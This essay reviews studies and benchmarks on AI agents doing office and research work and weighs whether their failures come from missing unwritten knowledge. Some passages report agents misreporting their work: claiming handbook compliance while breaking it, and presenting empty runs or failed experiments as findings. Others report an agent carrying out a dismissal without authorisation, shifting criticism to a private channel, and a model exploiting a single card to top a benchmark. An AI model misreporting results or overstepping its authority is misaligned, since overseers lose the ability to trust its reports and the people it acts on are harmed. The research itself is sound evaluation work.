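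Each day combines routine duties with a project that involves several departments. Only the colleagues can complete the parts of the project, so the agent has to ask the right people and follow up. New events during the day may change what is most urgent. For example, an agent might be halfway through a batch of refunds when the legal department finally replies about a contract due by five o'clock.

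Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%), and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%). Of the 18 models Wong tested, 13 solved fewer than 20%. With only 56 workdays, luck could explain some of the gap between the top two models, but hardly the gap between them and the bottom 13.

An agent fails the whole day if software finds that it missed a required result, delivered one late or did anything prohibited. This all-or-nothing scoring makes small differences in reliability look very large. Suppose that a workday has 20 duties (an invented number) and that an agent has the same chance of success at each, regardless of how it does on the others.

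| Chance of getting each duty right | Share of workdays solved |
|---|---|
| 92% | 19% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |

On these assumptions, a model that solves 19% of workdays gets 92% of its duties right, and Fable 5.2 gets about 98% right. These figures are only illustrative, because real mistakes tend to cluster. An agent that misreads a rule in the morning, for example, may apply it wrongly all day.

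Strict scoring makes sense if nobody will check the agent's work. A payroll clerk who pays 19 people correctly but sends the twentieth salary to a stranger has made a serious mistake. But people also leave work unfinished, and colleagues remind them the next morning. A manager who checks the agent's work each afternoon could get a lot of use from a model that fails most of Wong's workdays.

The simulation is also tidier than most companies. Its rules are in a handbook, and Wong used expert review and other checks to make sure that each day could be solved. Software can check whether the agent sent an invoice by three o'clock, but it would be hard to check automatically whether the covering note annoyed the customer. A single day also doesn't require the agent to remember what it promised someone last month, or to know which colleagues agree to do things and then don't do them.

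### Why the numbers differ so much

Scores are much lower on *SWE-CoWork*, a test for programming agents, than on *ORGWorld*, although both place the agent among simulated colleagues. *SWE-CoWork* has 101 assignments at a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what the agent needs (Xuan, 2026). The agent starts with a brief handover and has to find out the rest from colleagues and workplace records. Hidden tests then check the finished program.

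| Test | What the agent gets | Who or what judges | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | A brief and all the files | Human evaluators | Work at least as good as a paid professional's | 41.3% |
| GDPval | Full instructions for a short task | Experts | A good result in a comparison with a professional | Near parity in 2025 |
| Mertens and colleagues | A text task of about 1.5 hours | Experienced workers | Work that is good enough | Above 70% in 2025 |
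| ORGWorld | A handbook, nine systems and 15 colleagues | Software | Every duty done and nothing prohibited | 69.6% |
| SWE-CoWork | A brief handover and 26 colleagues | Software | The whole assignment | Under 8% |

Measured performance depends heavily on whether partial credit is given. The two leading models in Xuan's study passed about 63% of the tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. The agents would therefore appear able to do most of the job or hardly able to do it at all, depending on which figure was reported. In Epoch AI's tests on its own work, leading models similarly met about two-thirds of the marking criteria, but none met the standard for employees.

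A task can also provide all the information needed to do it without fully explaining what counts as good work. Mazeika and colleagues made sure that each brief and its files contained enough information to do the project, such as the measurements of a bathroom. But no brief explains everything that makes a floor plan look professional, and the researchers found that checklists failed to capture it too. In *ORGWorld*, by contrast, the agent may have to ask several people for what it needs, but software can decide whether it has succeeded. Having to get information from other people doesn't by itself make a test the hardest. Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the *ORGWorld* workdays, which involve colleagues, compared with 41.3% of the freelance projects, which don't.

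How much an agent has to find out still matters. In *SWE-CoWork*, agents have to gather requirements scattered among 26 people and records that sometimes conflict, then build working software. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the studies tested different sets of models on different work. Even so, a company that wants to use an agent would do well to ask how much of the job is finding out what is required.

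A high standard for success can also make steady progress look sudden. Mertens and colleagues found little evidence that AI abilities jump suddenly, yet the best score on the Remote Labor Index went from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. Steady improvement could produce a rise like this. Suppose that the quality of an agent's work varies from project to project along a bell curve. If the average is two standard deviations below what a client would accept, about 2% of projects pass. An improvement of one standard deviation raises this to 16%, and a further 0.8 raises it to 42%. The second improvement is slightly smaller than the first but adds nearly twice as many successful projects.

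Comparisons between agents support this explanation. Scale Labs reports that newer models consistently ranked above older ones even when all of them failed nearly every project. But this explanation probably doesn't account for the whole difference. On the same assumptions, the rise from 60% to 70% in the MIT study corresponds to an improvement of only about 0.3 standard deviations in 15 months. The MIT figures also stop just before those of the Remote Labor Index begin, so progress may have sped up.

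### What the scores suggest about unwritten knowledge

Fable 5.2's results fit the argument about training text fairly well. It did better at companies that had written their rules in a handbook, and worse on projects where success depended on an unwritten standard. Knowing what a client will accept is close to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge.

Other explanations fit the same results. The freelance projects involve far more pictures, video and 3D models than a simulated workday does, so weak vision could account for much of the gap. Software can check the results of a simulated workday but not whether an advertisement is appealing, so the explanation based on training rewards also predicts the gap. Many of the recorded failures, such as delivering an empty file, were also so basic that no theory of tacit knowledge is needed to explain them.

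Models' scores differ more than the argument would predict. Developers all draw heavily on the public web, so if gaps in that text were the main obstacle, their models should have similar trouble. But one model solved 69.6% of the workdays in *ORGWorld*, while 13 others each solved fewer than 20%. A larger or better-trained model may recover more from the same text, so these results are compatible with the argument, but only in its weak version, which concerns current models. The rise in the Remote Labor Index also counts against the stronger version, because it shows that whatever stopped agents from doing 93 of the 240 projects in October 2025 was not a permanent barrier.

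High scores wouldn't prove that models have practical knowledge either, because the tests leave out much of the work that most depends on it. None of them requires an agent to calm an angry client on the phone, or to work for a year with a manager who never says what she wants.

To find out whether missing knowledge causes the failures, researchers have to keep the task the same and change what the agent is told. Xuan did this with two models. Giving them the complete requirements at the start raised the share of tests they passed by about 16 percentage points but did not change the share of assignments they finished.

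## Do they fail at work because they lack unwritten knowledge?

The last step in the argument is that AI systems do poorly at office work because they lack knowledge that people rarely write down. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Epoch AI, which tested AI systems on its own work. The people who set the tasks also do them for a living, so they can tell whether the results are good.

### Epoch AI's attempts to automate itself

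In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and marked the results against the criteria it applies to its employees (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None met the standard, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

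The failures fit this argument. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of the house style when it produced its cluttered chart, but they were finished charts, so they couldn't show what the designers had decided to leave out.

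GPT-6 Astra made a different kind of mistake when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set too low a limit on how much text each model could produce, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these empty runs as a key finding about what the models could do. Most experienced researchers would check their settings if a fifth of their runs came back empty. They tend to learn to do this by making the mistake themselves and having a colleague catch it, and journal articles rarely mention discarded runs. But many textbooks advise ruling out dull explanations for a surprising result, so Astra may well have learned the advice and failed to apply it.

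No model met the standard on any task, but this is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If tasks are removed once a model can do them, the number passed will stay near zero however fast the models improve. The open-ended tasks are also the ones that no program can check, so the explanation based on training rewards predicts the same pattern.

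An earlier, smaller trial gives more evidence about the causes of failure. In February 2026 the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand three tasks to AI systems, which failed all of them. In one, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had to write a newsletter article from survey data, with Ho's earlier articles as a style guide. After about 40 comments from Ho over two rounds, the article still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. Ho blamed the model's weak data analysis and graphs, and its lack of information about Ho's writing preferences.

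Another task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter's website. ChatGPT Atlas, an AI system that operates a web browser, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. Difficulty using screens is a more likely explanation than a gap in the written record, since the real footnotes were in the document. Ho cites an estimate that the tasks AI systems can manage by looking at a screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than the ones they can manage in code. These systems are now well out of date, but the trial shows that a single office task can fail for several unrelated reasons.

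### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested judgement over a longer period. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan cited this trial as evidence of a chasm between checkable and open-ended work. The researchers gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so it could not look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for computing. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

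The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty set-ups on rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and wrote literature reviews that impressed the authors. But their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with ambitious ideas, dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets, and wrote up the failures as if they were substantial findings. One tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Another planned to spend 42 hours exploring but settled on a method after five.

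The agents in this trial made plenty of small corrections but never restarted a project. This could be because published papers leave out most abandoned approaches, so a model that learned about research from them would have seen few examples of someone giving up on a week's work and starting again.

However, the agents had access to much of the knowledge they seemed to lack. Each could send its draft to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and this reviewer made many of the same criticisms as the human experts. Both complained, for example, that the personality traits in one paper were hand-picked. The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of fixing the problems.

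The AI reviews did lack a sense of proportion. They listed fatal flaws beside trivial ones, and mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers the experts rejected outright. Knowing which criticisms are fatal is a good candidate for what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. It resembles the judgement of the gravitational-wave physicists who knew they could ignore a professional-looking paper. Both papers in the trial deserved rejection, though, so it can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

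The agents also managed their time badly. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, and one agent declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge what they can do in an hour because they learn from data about humans, who can't reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon as an agent can. If they are right, the distortion is unusual, because what people write about how long work takes is accurate for people but wrong for agents. But in a repeat of one experiment, using GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent made the opposite error. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had no money for the nearly 100 hours that remained.

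The agents also failed to follow some instructions that required no judgement. Both exceeded the length limit for the paper, and only one used a credit for a paid reviewing service, although both were told to.

The trial covered only two questions, and the reviewers had their own answers in mind and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge a further source of bias, since some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They disagree about whether to call the main problem a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an attachment to early ideas, and none of these labels explains what caused it.

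### Taste in research

Researchers use "taste" to mean a sense of which questions are worth asking and which results are worth pursuing. It is a common example of knowledge that people pick up from a supervisor and can't put into words.

Models seem to have some judgment about which ideas to try first. For both unpublished papers, the researchers thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early approaches. Hong and colleagues similarly found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. Published papers contain many hypotheses, so it isn't surprising that models can learn what a good one looks like. Those papers contain much less about what to do after the first few hypotheses fail.

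In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test of whether AI agents can invent a new machine learning technique. The agents had to match the performance gain from a method that human researchers had recently developed, in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models did not know of this method. Their best attempts achieved 15% of its gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

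A program can measure a gain in performance, so the lack of an automatic check doesn't easily explain this failure. But the comparison is demanding, because the human method was a published success and most human researchers trying to match it from scratch would probably fall short too. A fairer comparison would give the same task and budget to several people who had never seen the method.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) goes further and has an agent choose what to study. The agent produced five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop, which has lower standards than a main conference, and gave them low scores for novelty and generality. Nobody checked these ratings against human decisions. The kind of research also varied with the procedure the agent followed to form a question, so the same model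 might have produced more original work with a better procedure.

### When the requirements are written down

If agents fail because they lack knowledge, supplying it should fix their work. Xuan's *SWE-CoWork* study came close to testing this. Giving agents the complete requirements helped them pass more tests but not finish more assignments.

The two results are compatible because an assignment counts as finished only if everything works. Suppose an assignment has 20 hidden tests, and an agent passes 12 without the full requirements and 15 with them. The requirements helped, but the program still fails five tests, so the assignment is unfinished. Missing information therefore caused some of the errors, but the agents made enough other errors to fail the assignments even when they had the full requirements.

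The experiment tests only part of the argument. A list of requirements contains facts about one project, such as which file format the finance team needs, but not experienced engineers' general sense of when a program is ready to hand over. If agents lack that sense, that would also explain why the list helped them pass more tests but not finish more assignments.

In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) wrote down more of what the agent needed. They built 65 tasks at ten fictional companies in areas such as insurance, medical billing and human resources. Each task comes with a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages, based on one that a specialist adapted from real policies. They changed the rules from task to task, so an agent couldn't rely on what it remembered from elsewhere. Typically, the agent is asked to deal with the day's unread emails according to the handbook. Programs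 check whether it did everything the handbook required and nothing it prohibited.

In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting passed 36.2% of its trials, the highest rate among 30 model configurations. Most of the leading configurations passed fewer than 25%.

In one task, the handbook said that only two named people could authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who wasn't one of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee immediately. GPT-5.5 cut off the employee's access, asked for the final pay to be arranged and announced the departure on the company's chat system. In one trial it searched for written authorisation from the two named people, found none, and went ahead. In another task, a manager had to approve any item over $5,000. Claude Opus 4.8 looked into the approval of a $7,500 item that a junior analyst had posted for their own expense, but in its reasoning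 it confused the analyst with the Finance Controller and cleared the item.

In both failures, the rule was in the handbook and the agent had looked up the facts it needed to apply it, so ignorance of the rules can't explain either one. In nearly every failed trial, the agent also ended by confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook, sometimes citing the sections it had broken.

One could still argue that the dismissal case depends on unwritten knowledge. In many real offices, people know when an order from above overrides the handbook, and quite a few employees would have obeyed the vice-president. Panavas and colleagues give no score for people, so we don't know how a human clerk with a new 72-page handbook and an hour to work would have done. The agents were also told not to ask for clarification, whereas a sensible clerk would start by asking.

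*OWE-Bench* (2026) tested know-how instead of rules. It reports that instructions on how to work changed what agents did on long engineering tasks but not their scores. If the instructions were good, this suggests that the agents' main problem was not ignorance of good working methods. The agents also expected far higher scores than they got. The tasks were simulations, and the researchers chose them partly because agents struggled with them.

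For comparison, *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 software tasks collected from very senior engineers, each with a vague request and a list of criteria hidden from the model. More than half of the decisive criteria concern something other than whether the program works. For example, an agent might need to warn of a hazard that nobody mentioned, or avoid doing unnecessary work. The three best models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, passed between 31% and 34% of the time.

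That is only slightly below the 36.2% for written rules. If unwritten standards were the main obstacle, the gap would probably be much larger. The comparison is rough, because the two tests cover different work and different models, and the engineers built each *sudo L7* task around a point where a leading model had failed. The hidden standard is also somewhat unclear, since two engineers who judged the same work agreed on only about 85% of the individual criteria.

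### Small slips over long tasks

An agent that knows everything it needs can still fail because small chances of error add up, as they do across the duties in an *ORGWorld* workday. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has only an 8% chance of getting 50 independent steps right in a row. A person who made mistakes as often would do better, because people tend to notice their mistakes and go back to correct them.

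The tasks in *HANDBOOK.md* average 12.7 criteria each. On the same assumptions, an agent that met each criterion 92% of the time would pass 36.2% of trials. On this account, the best agent knows how to apply nearly all the rules but still fails nearly two-thirds of its trials.

The near misses allow a rough check on whether errors are independent. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting met every criterion in 21.9% of trials, which corresponds to an 89% chance of meeting each criterion if errors are independent. In that case, about 57% of its trials should have had at most one error, but about 46% did. For GPT-5.5, which had nearly the same pass rate, the figure was only about 32%. Errors therefore tend to cluster, partly because some tasks are longer or harder than others, and probably also because an agent that misreads one rule gets several things wrong as a result.

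Running the same task many times is a better way to tell whether an agent lacks knowledge or just makes slips. An agent that lacks a necessary fact should fail every time, while one that has it but is unreliable should sometimes succeed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested each model 20 times on each of the 507 tasks in Thinkingbox, such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to a program. In each task, a simulated customer or colleague makes a request and reveals further details only if the agent asks. Programs then check the company's records and, for a few tasks, the agent's final message.

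| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved on all 20 runs | The same, if every run had an equal and independent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.001% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.0002% |

The last column shows that failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved nearly half of the tasks every time, but its success rate on the rest was only about 36%. A constant rate of slips across all tasks therefore can't fully explain its failures.

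Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, looks more like the unreliable agent. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries. The roughly 11% it never solved account for less than a quarter of its failed runs. The rest were on tasks that it completed on another try, so a complete lack of the necessary knowledge doesn't explain these failures well. Partial knowledge still could, because a model that is unsure which of two rules applies will sometimes guess right.

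One result from Thinkingbox does support the argument about training text. Averaged over 14 models, the success rate was 58.8% for online shopping and 33.2% for car insurance. Tasks in both areas average between four and five actions, so slips that build up over a long task can't explain the gap. Li and colleagues suggest that models may be more familiar with the standard procedures of online shops. That is plausible, since people write about returning shoes far more often than about amending a claim file. But the written policy for insurance was also more than twice as long as the one for shopping, so the insurance tasks may just have been harder. Whatever the cause, the weakness was not permanent, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved 8.3% of the insurance tasks and the later Claude Opus 5 solved 65.8%.

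Li and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by their most obvious symptom. In about 80% of them, averaged over the models, the agent hadn't recovered from an error message, a search that found nothing or a step it wasn't yet allowed to take. Sometimes it carried on as though the step had worked. In only 7%, the main problem was an incomplete or contradictory answer to the customer, or a missing confirmation that the policy required. The researchers note that these are symptoms, not causes. But an error message is explicit, so ignoring one looks more like carelessness than a lack of tacit knowledge.

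### What a new employee wouldn't know either

Some unwritten office knowledge is specific to one firm, such as which client list is out of date or how Anson Ho likes articles to be written. A new employee with 20 years' experience lacks this knowledge too, so an AI system's lack of it is not evidence that training on text gave the system a distorted picture of people.

The rest of this unwritten knowledge is general, and experienced people bring it from previous jobs. They know that a chart for busy readers should make one point, and that a surprising result is usually a mistake. A company has little reason to put this in a handbook because it expects new employees to know it already. The argument about training text concerns this general knowledge.

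One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a competent person from another firm would have got the task right in their first week. The answers below are judgements about cases already described, and nobody has tested them on people.

| What went wrong | Would a competent newcomer have avoided it? | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| A cluttered chart, despite many examples | Probably | Weak general judgement about design |
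| An article that didn't suit its author's taste | Probably not | Missing local knowledge, among other things |
| Empty runs reported as a finding | Yes | Weak judgement, or advice not applied |
| Made-up footnotes | Yes | Poor use of a screen |
| A dismissal without authorisation | Perhaps | A written rule not applied |

Only the first and third cases give the argument much support, and in both the explanation based on training rewards does about as well.

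New employees also differ from AI agents in how they make up for what they don't know. They ask colleagues, notice how people react in meetings, and remember what they learn. An agent that starts each task afresh keeps nothing it learned from earlier ones. Some failures that look like missing knowledge may therefore happen because the agent had no chance to learn, which would be a fault in how companies use these systems.

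### Companies built for people

In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Ethan Mollick (2026) argues that much of the difficulty now lies with organisations. Executives in manufacturing, software, consulting and banking all tell him that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, and quickly finish projects that used to take dozens of people months. They also say that the company as a whole gets no such boost. The small teams encroach on the work of the legal and marketing departments, and nobody knows how to coordinate it all. Mollick largely blames AI systems being made for one person at a time, so that a company that gives AI to 10,000 employees has 10,000 private accounts and no advantage as an organisation.

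If Mollick is right, AI could have a modest effect on office work even if the models lacked no relevant knowledge. Mollick's evidence is conversations with executives, though, and those who have spent heavily on AI have reasons to remember the successes. Hong and colleagues instead explain the modest effect by pointing out that work which meets 65% of the criteria still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes. The two explanations may fit together, because three people who know a project well can check an AI system's work quickly, while a department that receives the same work from outside has to start from the beginning.

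Mollick faults the models. He thinks they are good at understanding what one person wants but much worse with groups. The models don't grasp who gets to decide something, how much people dislike looking foolish in front of colleagues, or how a reasonable piece of information might start a fight.

The clearest examples come from a study that Mollick describes, in which researchers at Google placed an AI agent on more than 20 real teams for five months. The agent got a lot of useful work done. But when someone casually asked how a poster was going, it shared the unfinished draft with everyone before the poster's owner was ready. It kept taking minor problems to senior people. When an engineering lead once told it to be quiet in a message the whole team could read, it replied privately, suggesting that such criticism belonged "offline".

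This case matches what the argument predicts more closely than any benchmark does, because the agent did the stated task and missed what everyone else involved understood. But the agent had probably learned that people dislike having their drafts passed around. Writers complain about it constantly, and models, when asked, estimate the average American's view of everyday behaviour very accurately. Like the planners in *NormAct*, the agent may have known the norm but not considered it.

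The agent's position on the team may also have been unclear. When Mollick's own team added Claude to its chat system, nobody knew whether it was an assistant, a colleague or a coordinator, so it took orders from everyone. A human newcomer has a job title and a manager, which help them work out whom to bother and with what. A company could tell an agent its role and who manages it, and require it, before sending a message, to name anyone who might object. If the blunders then mostly stopped, that would show the agent already knew enough about people to avoid them.

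## Can the missing knowledge be supplied?

A company's staff can tell an AI agent anything they can put into words, if they remember to mention it. Knowledge that nobody has stated is harder to supply. To supply it, developers can train models on pictures, speech, or records of people at work, and they can let agents learn from their own experience.

### Pictures and speech

Photographs capture things that nobody meant to report. Someone who photographs a birthday cake also photographs the yellow bananas on the table behind it, which a written account of the party would leave out. How interesting a banana's colour is hardly affects whether it appears in a photograph, so pictures can fill some of the gaps that reporting bias leaves in text. Paik and colleagues compared the colours that models and people associate with objects, and concluded that training on images reduced the effect of the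 bias but did not remove it.

One reason may be that models learn from pictures together with the words people attach to them, and those words have the same bias. Someone looking at a yellow banana has even less reason than a novelist to mention that it is yellow. Paik and colleagues also counted colour words in a collection of questions people wrote about images. The writers gave a colour in 0.7% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, and in 2.6% of mentions of objects that come in any colour. The second figure is about 3.6 times the first, almost exactly the same ratio as in books. These figures are rough because the collection is small, with half of the objects appearing 25 times or fewer.

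People also choose what to photograph. Suppose an office holds 500 routine meetings and two parties in a year, and staff take 20 photos at each party and one photo at every fiftieth meeting. Then 80% of their photos will show parties. Paik and colleagues considered estimating the true frequencies of colours by counting them in pictures, but decided against it, partly because image collections are skewed samples of the world. A camera that ran all day would avoid this problem, but most offices would not want one.

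Recorded speech would fill a different gap. It includes the hesitations, objections and second attempts that documents leave out, so a model could learn from it which explanations confused people. But recordings can be biased too. For example, many companies already record calls to their support lines, but most of the callers have a problem. There seems to be no published comparison of two models that differ only in whether they were trained on large amounts of ordinary conversation, so nobody knows how much practical knowledge speech would add.

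### Records of people at work

Finished documents leave out the work that went into them, but a screen recording captures some of that work. A developer can train a model to predict the next click or keystroke from what is on the screen, much as pretraining teaches it to predict the next word. If a designer makes a chart with six colours, looks at it for a while and removes three, the recording shows the correction.

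A recording of a designer at work doesn't show the reason for a decision, which may have been a phone call from the finance director, or the ideas the designer rejected before touching the mouse. Experts probably reject more ideas this way than beginners do, so a recording of an expert may reveal less about how to avoid mistakes. Doubao (2026), the ByteDance group behind a set of long practice tasks called EdgeBench, similarly points out that existing records of expert work omit the trial and error, and the interpretation of evidence, that led to the result. In EdgeBench, agents instead do their own trial and error in 12-hour runs.

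Developers can also pay experts to explain their reasoning as they work, or to write down how they would mark someone else's attempt. This should bring out much of what they know but don't normally say. But as with the photo captions, asking for one kind of detail may not bring out the others. An interviewer who doesn't know that the team distrusts a supplier won't ask about it. Explanations have limits even when experts try to be complete, as the checklists considered for the Remote Labor Index showed.

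The best evidence that recorded behaviour can correct a model comes from psychology. Training Centaur, a language model, on records of experiments made it better at predicting what people would do in new ones. But participants in those experiments mostly pressed keys, so the records captured nearly every choice that mattered. Records of office work can miss important choices, such as a decision not to copy someone in on an email.

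Training an agent in a simulated office doesn't require watching anybody. The agent could practise as often as the developer could afford at companies like those in *ORGWorld*, with a program rewarding it for each duty it completed. But somebody has to design the office, and designers, like writers, leave out what they take for granted. If language models also play the colleagues, they may be fairer and more logical than real ones, judging by how models behave in economic games. An agent trained only with them would be badly prepared for a manager who says "fine" but means the opposite.

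Using records of real work raises the question of consent. An employee may agree to have her screen recorded, but the recording will also include messages from clients and colleagues who have not agreed. She may not feel free to refuse her employer's request, even if she suspects that the recordings will help train an AI system to replace her. Deleting names gives people limited protection, since anyone on a team of six will still recognise a quarrel about the Christmas rota. Deleting sensitive exchanges would protect them better, but it would also remove examples from which a model could learn tact. People who know they are being recorded may also save their frank remarks for the corridor, making the record even less like real office life.

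### Copying good support workers

Unusually, much of the skilled work in customer support already exists as text. For *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,179 people who answered technical questions for a company's customers. About 1,300 of them received an AI assistant, according to the researchers' NBER summary, *The Economics of Generative AI*. It was trained on past support conversations and offered help in real time. Workers with access resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Novices and low-skilled workers resolved 34% more, while experienced and highly skilled workers hardly improved. The version published in 2025 reports an average gain of 15% and a slight fall in the quality of the most skilled workers' output.

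The researchers think the assistant passed on tacit knowledge. An experienced support worker knows which fault usually lies behind a vague complaint and how to keep an angry customer talking long enough to find it. She may never have explained this to anyone, but her conversations show her doing it. A model trained on enough such conversations can learn which replies tend to work without learning why. Similarly, the builders of the TEA laser copied the position of the capacitor without knowing why it worked.

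This explanation predicts that beginners will gain most and experts least, since experts already know what the assistant teaches. It also predicts that beginners will start to write like experts. The review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that an analysis of the conversations suggested they did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their evidence on this point suggestive, and say that the assistant helped newer workers gain the benefits of experience sooner.

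Better English could produce the same pattern. *Generative AI at Work* reports that the assistant improved workers' fluency, particularly among those based abroad. Ready-made sentences in good English would help weak writers most and make their messages look more like an expert's, even if the sentences contained no expertise. The assistant may also have saved beginners from searching for facts already in the company's documentation. Researchers could separate these explanations by training one assistant on the best workers' conversations and another on those of average workers. If novices improved equally with both, the gain would have little to do with expert knowledge.

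The company also introduced the assistant in stages, not at random, so workers who received it early may have differed from the rest. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. At the start of each chat, their assistant drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, and the worker could use, edit or ignore them.

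Workers with the assistant finished chats sooner and received higher customer ratings, but their customers were about as likely as others to come back with the same problem within three days. If the assistant had passed on problem-solving skill, these repeat contacts should have fallen, so the result seems to count against the tacit-knowledge explanation. It isn't decisive, because Alibaba's workers follow fairly standard procedures for refunds and returns, and the experts may have had little extra problem-solving skill to pass on. They may still have been better at making customers feel well treated, which the ratings would reflect.

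As in the earlier study, the weakest workers benefited most. The top fifth did worse, with lower ratings and more repeat contacts. Ni and colleagues attribute this to disrupted routines. Alibaba's workers handle several chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. These workers are unlikely to have done worse by trusting bad suggestions, since they used the assistant less than others did and were more sceptical of it.

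Both studies measured how well people worked with an assistant, so neither shows that a system with the same training could do the job alone. The workers could reject a suggestion that would have offended the customer. Customer support is also a favourable case, because a company has thousands of similar conversations and knows how they ended. A finance director may persuade the board to drop a bad acquisition only once in a career, in a conversation that nobody records.

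Learning from the best workers may also be unfair to them, because their conversations are the most worth copying but the assistant helped them least. Unless employers reward them for what they contribute, these workers have little reason to let a system monitor them.

### Lee's temps

All of these remedies give a model knowledge before it starts work. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) argues in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* that this isn't enough, because people learn much of what they know by doing the job.

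Lee begins with an experiment in which he gave ChatGPT nine paragraphs of his unpublished 2012 essay about a theft of maple syrup. It confidently named him as the author but couldn't point to any specific clue. Lee concludes that models, like people, have implicit knowledge that they can't explain. But people form new hunches all day, while a model forms nearly all of its hunches in training. Developers then freeze its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

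A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, which for leading models was about a million tokens (short pieces of text) when Lee was writing. An agent can still work on a longer job by writing notes to itself. Lee compares this to an office that hires a different temp every week, each of whom spends the last few hours documenting the work for the next. This might be good enough for a receptionist's job, but it would work badly for someone who has advised the same clients for years, or for a researcher whose understanding of a problem builds up over months.

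Lee accepts that a model reads far faster than a temp. As an intern at Google in 2010, he had to read for weeks before he could add one column to a database, and an AI system wouldn't need that long. But he argues that some knowledge can't go into the notes at all. If an agent can't put a hunch into words or code, the next session won't have it. Lee suspects that original ideas usually begin as such hunches, so he expects people to keep doing the deep thinking for at least a few more years.

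The argument is good, but it doesn't account for the possibility that an agent can pass on a hunch through its notes without stating it. An agent that has developed a feel for what a client likes could save 50 drafts the client accepted and 50 the client rejected. The next session could read these and form much the same hunch. How well this works depends on how much a model can learn from reading examples, which Lee thinks is far less than it learns in training. A developer could also train the next version of the model on records of the job. That would change the weights, but only months later and only for work the developer had chosen to include.

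### Learning a board game

The most direct test of whether agents learn from practice is Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, named after a board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised how to win, and because it consists almost entirely of cards, so weak vision matters less. The agent gets the rulebook and plays the opening part of the game ten times, taking notes. Its score is the better of its last two attempts, out of 21 objectives.

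The first results supported Lee. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), leading models did not improve over 30 attempts. They were especially bad at avoiding fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the cards run out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round, a player making random moves loses 3.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost 2.1. As a result, the expert's day lasted about 15 rounds, and the models' days lasted fewer than eight. The models also kept returning to a few types of deck, although the best deck may be worth twice as many points as the worst.

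Epoch AI then gave the models a guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of, but they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Missing knowledge was therefore only part of the problem, although a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

Within months, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single card, Epoch AI reported in October. Although the best human player had used the same card, Epoch AI banned it because it let players skip much of the planning that the test was meant to measure.

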